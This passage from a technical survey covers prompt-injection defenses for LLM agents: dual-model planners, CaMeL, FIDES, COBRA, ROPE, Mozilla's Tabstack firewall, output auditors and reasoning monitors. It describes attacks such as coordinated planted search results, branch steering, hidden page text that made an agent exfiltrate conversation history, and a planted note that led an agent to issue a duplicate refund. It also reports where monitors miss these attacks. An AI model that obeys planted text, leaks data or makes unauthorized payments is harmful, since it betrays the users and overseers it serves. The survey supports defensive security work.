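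A guarantee for the whole report would have to cover every question that planted text could lead the agent to ask and every set of results those questions could return. Neither has an obvious limit unless a separate planner fixes the questions before the agent reads any pages. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for multi-round research as an open problem.

Even if the attacker couldn't influence the questions, a chain of five would be unlikely to have a guarantee for every question. If each question independently had a 69% chance of a guarantee, as in the multiple-choice test, all five would have one only 16% of the time (0.69⁵).

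An attack called Breadcrumbing exploits the rounds of searching more directly. A single planted page often has little effect on a modern search agent, because the agent keeps searching and compares what it finds. In Breadcrumbing, the attacker adds one entry to the results of every query and coordinates the entries across the whole search. Luo and colleagues report that this raises the success rate significantly. Even if only one result in ten is planted, the agent finds new support for the attacker's claim every time it checks. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an attacker's strength by the number of entries per round. The attacker needs control of an advertising slot or a compromised search service, which is much more access than the camping-forum seller has.

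*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only publish documents, using GPT Researcher, an open system that searches once before it plans its subtasks. The planted documents build a false argument, each using the conclusions of earlier ones as premises. If the first search returns some of them, the planner may create a subtask about the false argument, and the search for that subtask tends to return more of the planted documents.

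Pan and colleagues measured the share of each report's claims that matched the planted ones, giving more weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the topic than to isolated facts. With five planted documents competing against real search results, the weighted share averaged 26.4% over 25 questions. In a test with three documents, it stayed between 13% and 16% however many levels of follow-up research the agent did. But the planted material changed from slanted framing in shallow reports to statements of fact in deeper ones, which are harder for a reader to notice.

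Their defense, root query anchoring, shows the planner the user's original question again whenever it writes follow-up questions. On ten of the questions, this cut the weighted share from 38.5% to 18.3% and made the reports more useful. But, as Luo and colleagues point out, good research also moves away from the original question. An attacker's question can also stay close to it. The search for the rival's recall would probably get past this defense, since anyone comparing power stations has good reason to ask about fire risk.

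## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Architectural separation prevents untrusted text from choosing privileged actions, even if the text misleads a model. For example, if a planner fixes every step before the agent reads any pages, planted text cannot add a search or an email. Labels and training are meant to make a model handle outside text properly, whereas architectural separation assumes that the model reading a page may accept or follow anything on it, and therefore does not let that model take dangerous actions.

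### A planner and a reader

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, the best-known version of this separation, in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A planner reads the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. A reader processes the untrusted text and has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores each untrusted text under a name that the planner can use to refer to the text without reading it.

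The power-station task would go like this:

1. The planner requests a search and the top 20 pages. The orchestrator fetches them, stores the text as PAGES, and tells the planner only that PAGES exists.
2. The planner writes a question for the reader, such as "compare these models by price and run time", and attaches the name PAGES. The orchestrator swaps in the real text and stores the reader's answer as REPORT.
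3. The planner calls the email tool with the brother's address, taken from the user's contacts, and the name REPORT. The orchestrator inserts the text and sends the email.

In the command version of the forum thread, the reader may well follow the order to rank the Corvane first, since ranking is part of its job. But it can do nothing with the outside address except write it into REPORT. The email tool takes its recipient from a different field, so only the brother gets the email. In the claim version, the reader puts the 30 hours and the false recall into REPORT, and the brother receives them in the email.

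### CaMeL's plan and labels

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a full system built on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that its planner writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter then runs. For the power stations, the program might look like this:

```
pages   = search_and_fetch("portable power station run time tests", 20)
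facts   = ask_reader("List each model's price and measured run time", pages)
report  = ask_reader("Write a comparison of these models", facts)
brother = find_contact("brother")
send_email(to=brother, body=report)
```

The program calls the reader like any other function, and nothing on the 20 pages can add a sixth line.

A fixed program is not enough by itself, because an attacker can still tamper with the data in a well-chosen call. One plan in *CaMeLoT* reads a chat channel, has the reader find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends a meeting time to that address. These are the steps the user wanted, but anyone who can post in the channel could plant a different address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that looks at the tool,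 the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A sensible policy for the email tool would treat the values in the power-station task as follows:

| Value | Source | Policy's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The brother's address | The user's contacts | Accept as recipient |
| The report | Web pages, through the reader | Accept as body, refuse as recipient |
| An address in the forum thread | A web page | Refuse as recipient |

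Someone has to write these policies, and each one checks only a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. It can enforce rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If the program breaks a rule, the check reports how, and the planner can write a new program. Because the check simplifies loops, it also rejects some safe programs.

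*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on an extension of AgentDojo in which agents delegate jobs to one another. Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, so in that test the fixed program alone blocked nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

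CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life that often require an agent to change its plan. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that it completed none of them with any of four models. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger planners might have managed some. But AgentDojo also suits this design unusually well. Its plans average only five tool calls (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026), and a planner can foresee most of what might happen, so CaMeL's good utility there is weak evidence about open-ended work.

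### How FIDES combines labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time and can react to whatever it is allowed to see. Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent makes something new out of x and y, the labels combine like this:

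integrity(x, y) = trusted if both x and y are trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Combined text is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the whole. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have written a text. Combining texts merges their lists, since anyone who could have influenced one part could have influenced the whole.

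Suppose the user also asks the agent to consider her budget, which is in a private note that only she and her brother may read.

| Value | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget note | Trusted | The user and her brother |
| Forum thread | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Report using both | Untrusted | The user and her brother |

FIDES can require that the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient be trusted, but allow the body to be untrusted. It can also require that every recipient be permitted to read the body. The email to the brother passes both tests. An email to the outside address fails both, because the address came from a forum thread and its owner isn't permitted to read the budget.

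If the planner read the thread, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in a variable and leaves trusted text visible. When the planner needs to know something about hidden text, it can ask the reader a question with a restricted answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The reader may tell the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A stranger could still cause a bogus appointment, but couldn't send the planner a command through a yes-or-no answer.

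Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded by their count. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three, but the researchers inspected these and did not consider them real successes. The labels were rather convenient, though, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer in real use has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

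The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent finds along the way.

| | Office software | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
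| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Average completion across the four workplaces drops from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with policies. About 24 of those 34 points are lost before any policy applies. GPT-4o often confused the variable names or made calls it didn't need, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The rest of the loss is harder to fix because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent.

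### Six patterns and the tasks they exclude

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents that can do less and describe six patterns for this. The last column below shows what each restriction implies.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything that requires reading a result, including all web research |
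| Plan then execute | Tool results cannot change the list of actions | Tasks whose next step depends on a result |
| Map-reduce | A model without dangerous tools reads each document alone, and no free text from it reaches a model that can act | Tasks that combine detailed text from several documents |
| Dual model | The planner cannot read untrusted text, and the reader cannot use tools | Tasks in which the planner must read a text to know what to do |
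| Code then execute | Untrusted text cannot change the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand |
| Context minimization | The user's request does not stay in the model's input while it writes the answer | Answers that depend on the user's exact words |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Context minimization instead guards against instructions that the user may have unknowingly copied from a malicious website into their own message.

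The stricter patterns also limit how much planted text can distort the result. In the map-reduce example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by planting a fake invoice. Under plan-then-execute, by contrast, a planted calendar entry can rewrite the whole body of an email to the user's boss.

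Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for a product recommender, which is close to the power-station task. A separate model could read each page and return each battery's run time in hours, and ordinary code could compare the numbers. As in RobustRAG, the forum thread could not affect how the agent read the other pages, so it would contribute only one false number. But the brother would get a table of figures without the explanation of why the tests differ.

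### What the guarantee covers

A fixed plan provides control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping an agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among branches already in the plan but cannot add one. This guarantee, which no cleaner or detector can provide, holds even if the reading model obeys every planted instruction, so an attacker gains nothing by finding better wording.

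The guarantee does not cover the reader's answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study, concludes that an injection under this pattern "can only make an answer wrong", and that the plan then uses that answer. This can still do harm in several ways:

- **A false value can fill a permitted field.** The Corvane's 30 hours goes into the body of an email that the user did ask for.
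- **The reader can leak something.** In one of the study's examples, an injection makes the reader quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Confidentiality labels can stop this, but a dual-model agent without labels cannot.
- **A false answer can select the wrong branch.** If the program includes "leave out any model under recall", the seller's lie removes the rival from the report. Every line that ran was one the planner wrote.

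Labels do not fully solve the problem of branches. In one plan from the formal study, the untrusted text affects which branch runs but not the value that the branch passes on, so tracking the data is not enough. FIDES has a related gap, which Costa and colleagues accept to keep the system usable. It controls where private data goes, but someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may learn a little about that data from which calls the agent makes.

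The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained planted text. A lead agent had its reader summarize them, and its program pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats everything in a request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted text directly and planned an extra email to an outside address. All three agents followed their own plans. The researchers show that, under a mild assumption, any such hierarchy of agents violates control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

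The paper's proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it in the paper's benchmark. It completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest with the strongest models. A deep-research agent with subagents could have the weakness that multi-CaMeL is meant to fix. If the lead agent copies a finding from the web into an assignment, the subagent's planner receives it as a trusted instruction.

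### Research and browsing with a plan written blind

A research agent's plan could include a loop that gets a list of claims to check from the reading model and then searches for each one. The agent would satisfy control-flow integrity because the planner wrote the loop. But the content of the pages would determine the search terms, so the seller could still trigger the search for a recall.

A stricter planner would also write the search queries before the agent reads any pages. "Search for recalls of every model in the comparison" is a good query to write in advance, and the seller can't influence it. But if the hobbyist's blog mentions a fault that nobody had thought to ask about, this agent can't follow it up. With either planner, the final comparison depends on what the reading model found. So for an agent that only writes reports, separation protects against the few harmful actions it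 can take but does little to protect its conclusions.

Web navigation is even harder because an agent normally has to look at each page to decide where to click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes one large program before seeing any screen content, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A separate model describes what is on the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons. The planner's programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each program never runs.

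The best-known result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user normally gets one attempt, and it isn't always obvious which of five results is right. A version based on FIDES had similar success rates on a set of 60 tasks, but it used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent because it calls the planner at every step. The CaMeL version used about twice as many tokens as the undefended agent.

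These branches give attackers more opportunities. In branch steering, an attacker makes a page look as if a certain branch applies. For example, an advertisement that resembles a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the advertiser's site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and consulting a second model. Attacks got past both defenses, and broader checks flagged too many harmless pages.

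*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a firmer approach called COBRA. Before the agent sees any page, the planner also decides what each branch may do, including which sites it may contact and what values it may submit. Software outside the model then checks every web request and tool call against those limits. On 74 attacks suitable for ordinary agents, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-model agent. None of the full set of 199 attacks worked against COBRA. When no attack was present, COBRA kept 97% of the plain dual-model agent's utility.

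The zero partly reflects the test's design, since an attack counts as successful only if it breaks the limits that COBRA enforces. Results on benchmarks built by others are more informative. On WASP, when COBRA had only a list of the sites the agent could contact, it blocked all five attacks that went to another site but missed all 14 that misused the permitted site, for example by adding an access key to the user's project when she had asked for a comment. With an approved list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Few websites publish such a list, and lists generated by a crawler contained every necessary operation for only about 70% of tasks.

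COBRA also makes a strong model complete considerably fewer tasks. On 361 computer tasks, again with up to five attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of anticipating what will be on the screen.

### When the page has to make the decision

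Some requests can't be fully planned in advance because the user wants the agent to find out what to do. For example, to carry out "Pay my latest electricity bill", the agent has to get the amount and account number from the bill. Two 2026 systems handle such requests by dropping the blind planner. The agent reads everything, and the defense examines each action that would change something.

Weng and colleagues built ARGUS to ask whether the evidence for an action is sound. It works in four steps:

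1. It records every text the agent reads and what led the agent to it.
2. A language model marks each passage of a new text as benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and has support from earlier evidence.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the model traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of those are anomalous, it checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same argument.
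4. The model also checks that the action stays within the user's original request.

In the electricity bill example, an attacker might plant a note requesting a second payment as a "service charge". ARGUS blocks that payment because nothing else the agent has read supports it, and lets the real payment through.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on their own benchmark, which has 40 tasks of this kind and eight attacks on each. It cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, while utility without attacks fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of two tasks. Under attack, the agent completed only 34% of its tasks, slightly fewer than without a defense, so ARGUS prevented harm more often than it enabled the agent to finish the user's task. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, attack success rose only to 5.9%. But they rewrote each attack just once, which is a much weaker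 test than an automated attacker making dozens of attempts. ARGUS also offers no guarantee, because a language model makes all of these judgments.

ROPE, from Ma and colleagues, does offer one. Before the task starts, a language model that sees only trusted input, mainly the user's request, sets a rule for each sensitive field, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule says where the value may come from:

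- the user's request or her own account identity
- a source she named, if the platform can verify it, such as a signed email from Alice
- her own records, such as past transactions

Software with fixed rules records the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent proposes a payment, the software checks that the recipient appears, exactly and in full, in a permitted source. If the platform's records of origin are correct and its list of sensitive fields is complete, a value that appears only in text an attacker could write cannot enter a sensitive field, however that text is worded.

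The rule about named sources recovers utility. If the user writes "do what Alice asks in her email", ROPE accepts values from Alice's verified email but not from a stranger's message signed "Alice". On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time across the four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% with no defense and 18.3% with DRIFT, the best rival with a low attack success rate. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped create AgentDyn, so a test on open-ended tasks written by others would be useful.

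Ma and colleagues also tested an electricity bill, which ROPE refused to pay because the account number appeared only in the bill, and anyone could have written the bill. Refusals of this kind accounted for 83 of the 96 honest tasks that failed after ROPE blocked something. ARGUS would probably have paid. Neither system can tell a real bill from a convincing forgery by reading it, so ROPE risks refusing real bills and ARGUS risks paying forged ones. For payments, ROPE's refusal seems the better default, because the user can supply the account number herself but may never recover money sent to a forger. For something easy to undo, such as a calendar entry, ARGUS's judgment may be good enough.

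Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 attacks beat ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent recommended a hotel that the planted text was promoting, with no tool call for ROPE to check. This is the same problem as the promoted Corvane. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate recipient. The remaining seven involved values that the user had left entirely to untrusted text. ROPE leaves the wording of messages unrestricted because an agent that could only copy text from trusted sources couldn't write a summary.

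### Mozilla's repair of Tabstack

Companies have started to use parts of this approach in products. Tabstack is a Mozilla service whose agent browses websites and fills in forms for a user. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a flaw that researchers at the browser company Brave reported on May 13, 2026. They asked the agent to summarize a page with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. The agent went to another site, pasted the user's conversation history into a form and submitted it. Its reasoning treated these steps as part of the task.

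Mozilla assumed that planted text would sometimes fool the model again, so it put a firewall between the model's decisions and the browser. The firewall checks what kind of field the agent wants to fill, where the value came from and whether a person approved it, and ignores the wording of the page. The agent may use search boxes and date pickers, but it can't fill in free-text or sensitive fields by itself or submit a form containing unapproved data. It may send searches only to the site it is already on.

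Some customers need an agent that fills in forms on other sites, so customers can list sites they trust or turn the protection off. A starting address supplied by the customer counts as permission to use that site, but an address the agent found does not, since a page may have suggested it. When the firewall blocks something, the instructions for changing the settings go only to the user, not the model, so that planted text can't lead the agent to persuade the user to disable the firewall.

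This is a weaker separation than CaMeL's, because one model still reads the pages and chooses the actions. Planted text can change what the agent tries to do, and the firewall limits only what it can do with forms. The benefit is that the agent can react to each page as it appears. Mozilla also wraps web text in tags that mark it as external, and calls this boundary structural. But the firewall is more reliable than the tags, which, like other labels, work only if the model follows them.

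Brave confirmed the repair on June 1, less than three weeks after reporting the flaw. Mozilla has not published attack success rates or the number of legitimate forms that the firewall blocks, so we don't know how much the firewall inconveniences customers. The update also requires every value in the agent's answer to come from a page, a tool result or the user's request. That should reduce invented facts, but the 30-hour figure for the Corvane would still pass because it appears on a page.

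## Auditing actions and reports before they take effect

If the forum thread gets past every earlier defense and misleads the agent, output auditing can still hold the email while it checks a few fields, but it has to check every sentence of the comparison.

### Fixed rules for recipients, links and secrets

Some useful auditors are ordinary programs with no AI model. The simplest compares an email's recipients with the addresses the user named or has in her contacts, much as SPILLWAY and ROPE do.

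Links need a check too, because a hijacked agent can add private text to a web address, and the site's owner receives that text when somebody opens the link. A program can prevent this by allowing only links that exactly match an address from the user or a search result. This rule also rejects some harmless links, such as one that the agent shortened, but the agent can usually use the original instead.

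Card numbers and access keys have recognizable formats, so a program can search outgoing text for them. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's open-source set of agent defenses, to which developers can add such scanners by writing a text pattern. Private notes have no fixed format, so patterns can't catch them all. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a filter that screens the user's data before the agent receives it. The filter passes each item on, makes it less specific or withholds it, so the agent can't leak the details that were removed. An assistant arranging a meeting, for example, might learn only that the user is free on Tuesday.

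*NetInjectBench* (2026) compares a fixed list of allowed actions with a model's judgment as defenses for agents that manage computer networks. Undefended agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. A second pass by a language model, with the untrusted material removed, cut this to 10%, and the fixed list cut it to 5%. The list isn't necessarily the better defense, though, because it may also block changes that an operator has approved.

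### Tracing a call to the text behind it

None of these rules takes account of what the user asked for. An auditor that does can work through a pending call like this:

1. The software around the agent holds the call, here an email with two recipients.
2. The auditor checks whether the user's request gives the agent a reason to use this tool now.
3. It searches everything the agent has read for the text that supplied each argument. The brother's address leads to the contacts, and the outside address leads to the forum thread.
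4. It judges whether that source should have supplied that argument.
5. It releases the call, blocks it, or removes the planted text and has the agent choose again.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might use next, and ActGuard compares the next call with that prediction. The prediction doesn't restrict the agent. Even without attacks, it was correct only 59% to 72% of the time, so enforcing it would block a lot of legitimate work. Complete plans written at the start were correct only 10% to 16% of the time.

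If the proposed tool is unexpected, ActGuard looks for the text that prompted it. It splits the outside text into chunks of 80 to 180 characters, picks the five most relevant to the call, and hides them one at a time. Like CausalArmor, it has a small model measure the influence of each chunk s, but it compares the effect on the proposed tool f with the effect on the expected tool g:

score(s) = log [P(f) / P(f without s)] − log [P(g) / P(g without s)]

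ActGuard also divides each term in the score by the number of tokens in the tool's name. Suppose hiding a chunk lowers the probability of the proposed tool from 0.6 to 0.02 and raises that of the expected tool from 0.3 to 0.9. If both names are one token long, the score is log 30 + log 3, or about 4.5. Any chunk with a score above zero goes to a verifier.

A separate search retrieves the five chunks closest to the arguments. In the command version of the forum thread, only this search helps. The user asked for an email, so the use of the email tool is expected, but searching for the outside address retrieves the seller's reply.

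The verifier, a second language model, reads the suspect chunks and their neighbors alongside the user's request and the proposed call. ActGuard blanks out whatever the verifier identifies as a planted instruction. The agent then chooses its action again, and ActGuard audits the new action.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, attack success fell from 51.1% to 2.1%. The agent completed 47.5% of its tasks under attack, compared with 35.4% without a defense, but each task took 106 seconds instead of 54. They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using AgentDyn's tasks from daily life:

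| Version of ActGuard | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.0% | 52.5% |
| Without the comparison to an expected tool | 6.5% | 50.0% |
| Without the probability scores | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Without the search for relevant chunks | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Without the argument check | 24.5% | 44.0% |

Checking only which tool the agent calls lets about one attack in four succeed. Checking the call's arguments as well adds less than 4% overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

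The choice of verifier mostly affected utility. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini both caught more than 97% of the planted text, but 31% of what GPT-4o-mini flagged was harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the agent completed 24% of its tasks under attack, about half as many as with GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks designed around ActGuard, and neither raised the attack success rate. Both used fixed text, so it is unclear how well ActGuard would work against an attacker who keeps revising it.

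### What each auditor sees

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an auditor that checks whether a pending call is relevant to the user's goals instead of looking for signs of harm. A language model lists those goals and extracts every instruction from the agent's plans and the text the agent reads. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction or tool call contributes to each goal. If an item scores zero for every goal, and only then, Task Shield flags it and reminds the agent of the user's goals. Copying the email to a stranger should score zero, but an order to rank the Corvane first might score higher, because ranking is part of comparing.

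*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a hijacked agent's actions depend less on the user's request. It runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarizing the content and following any instructions in it. If both runs propose nearly the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside text and stops the agent. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

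The paper also offers a guarantee for a version with many second runs, each using a different neutral task. If n runs make independent errors, the chance that their average leads to the wrong verdict is at most

exp(−2n × d²)

where d is the distance between the decision threshold and the average similarity score. With 100 runs and a distance of 0.2, the bound is about 0.03%. But 100 extra runs would be very expensive, and runs of one model on the same page probably make similar mistakes. The version that Zhu and colleagues tested uses one extra run and doesn't have this guarantee.

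*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) reverses MELON's experiment by keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. For example, it rewrites "You should send the report" to say that the text says the report should be sent. It allows a call if the agent still proposes it, or something equivalent, after reading the weakened version. The real run still uses the original text, so the agent doesn't lose details it needs.

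LlamaFirewall's alignment check also examines the agent's reasoning. It covers the whole record of a run and flags departures from the user's stated objective, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*. Chennabasappa and colleagues called the check experimental in April 2025, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

| Auditor | What it compares | Attacks | Clean tasks | Added cost |
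|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Instructions and calls with the user's goals | Success fell from 47.7% to 2.1% | Utility rose from 69.1% to 73.2% | Model calls to check each message |
| MELON | The call with a run that lacks the user's request | Success fell from 51.0% to 1.0% | False-positive rate of 9.3%; utility fell from 80.4% to 68.0% | About twice the model cost |
| AttriGuard | The call with a run on weakened outside text | No fixed attack succeeded | Utility fell by about 3% | About twice the tokens |
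| Alignment check | The agent's reasoning and actions with the user's objective | Miss rate of 17% | False-positive rate of 2.5% | Not reported |

The figures for Task Shield and MELON come from the same AgentDojo attack on GPT-4o, so they are fairly comparable. The main difference is that Task Shield lets the agent continue after an alarm, while MELON ends the run. Under attack, the agent completed 70% of its tasks with Task Shield and 33% with MELON. Averaged over four attacks, the attack success rate with MELON was only 0.24%.

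The alignment check's figures come from Meta's own test data, as reported in *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI article. LlamaFirewall as a whole cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but it also includes a text classifier, so the reduction isn't due to the alignment check alone.

MELON's false alarms came from nine tasks in which the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are real security risks. Even if so, the user still doesn't get what she asked for. When testing AttriGuard on AgentDojo, He and colleagues excluded four tasks partly for this reason, so AttriGuard's small loss of utility may be larger in practice.

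On newer tests, the auditors let much more through. *ClawGuard* (2026) reports results for Task Shield and MELON on three benchmarks. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the agent, attacks succeeded 61% to 69% of the time without a defense, 45% to 47% with MELON, and 31% to 38% with Task Shield. With some other agents, the rates were near zero. Because *ClawGuard* presents a rival defense, these two may not have been tuned carefully, but the gap is too large to ignore. In tests by He and colleagues that let attackers adapt, AttriGuard failed 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent, while the other defenses that had done well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time.

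Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 48 worked through the agent's reply instead of a tool call, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. AttriGuard is not meant to catch such attacks. The Corvane recommendation is out of scope for both auditors.

### Attacks that unfold over several steps

A false claim can also lead to a harmful action. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handled refunds for a shop. In a clean run, it issued two refunds and noted that a third customer had already received one. In the attacked run, an attacker planted a note saying that the third customer's refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then paid the customer another $3,612.59. It finished the rest of the job normally and listed the payment in its report.

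Liu, Han and colleagues collected 479 such attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. An AI system studied a recording of a clean run, designed an attack for that task and finalized its text before the agent started again. The researchers kept only attacks that succeeded in at least two connected steps while the agent continued its work. About 87% took three or more steps. Because the researchers discarded the failures, the collection shows that these attacks are possible but does not measure how often they work.

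Each attack has a matching clean run, and the researchers divided both into the moments when an auditor could step in. They call these boundary actions. A boundary action is a complete message or tool call that is about to do at least one of the following:

- change another system or send information to someone
- create, change or delete something that will remain after the run
- deliver a result

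The auditor sees the starting instructions, everything the agent has read and done so far, and the pending action. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning or anything that happens later. It should block an action only if the action's effect depends on the planted text and achieves the attacker's goal or brings it materially closer. By this standard, the auditor should block 1,140 of the 3,112 boundary actions and allow the rest, including those from attacked runs.

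This is a demanding test, because even agents that are working properly constantly use text that an attacker could have written. A rule that blocked every action influenced by such text would block 84% to 100% of harmless actions. The paper's own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), therefore asks a model where the value of each important part of an action came from and what led the agent to include it. Copying an amount from the planted note would be ordinary use of data, but treating the note as a reason to pay again would not, especially when other records contradict it. Before PAA blocks an action, a program checks that the passages the model cites exist.

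The table shows the results with the first three auditors running on Claude Sonnet 5. VIGIL compares actions with the user's intent, and AgentDoG is a small model trained to recognize risky actions.

| Auditor | Claude Code: miss rate | Claude Code: false-positive rate | Codex: miss rate | Codex: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | 14% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| ARGUS | 56% | 33% | 53% | 16% |
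| VIGIL | 83% | 14% | 69% | 23% |
| AgentDoG | 60% | 41% | 68% | 27% |

ARGUS had done well in its creators' tests, so these miss rates are surprisingly high. They are high partly because ARGUS and VIGIL can't judge final messages, which the scoring counts as released. On tool calls alone, ARGUS missed 25% of harmful actions on Claude Code and 22% on Codex, but it blocked 48% and 20% of the harmless ones. On both, PAA missed about 13% of harmful actions and blocked 7% of harmless ones.

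PAA's results depended on the model it used. With GPT-5.5, it missed 11% of attacks on Claude Code and 32% on Codex, and its false-positive rates rose to 22% and 14%, respectively. PAA was the only auditor whose creators built the benchmark. None of the attacks targeted the auditor.

PAA with Sonnet 5 would have interrupted 5% to 7% of the clean runs that contained an action it could block, and it would have withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all clean runs. In 88% to 89% of attacked runs, the first action it blocked was harmful. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could recover after a block and finish its task.

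### How early a monitor can tell

All of these auditors wait for a complete action. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might step in sooner, if the agent has already committed itself by then. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when this happens. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when an agent first read the planted text, then ran the rest several times from the same point. The share of the outcome already fixed at that moment is

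V = variance of p / [q × (1 − q)]

where p is how often the agent obeys from one starting point, and q is how often it obeys overall. If the agent always obeys from half the starting points and never from the others, V is 1. If it obeys half the time from every starting point, V is 0.

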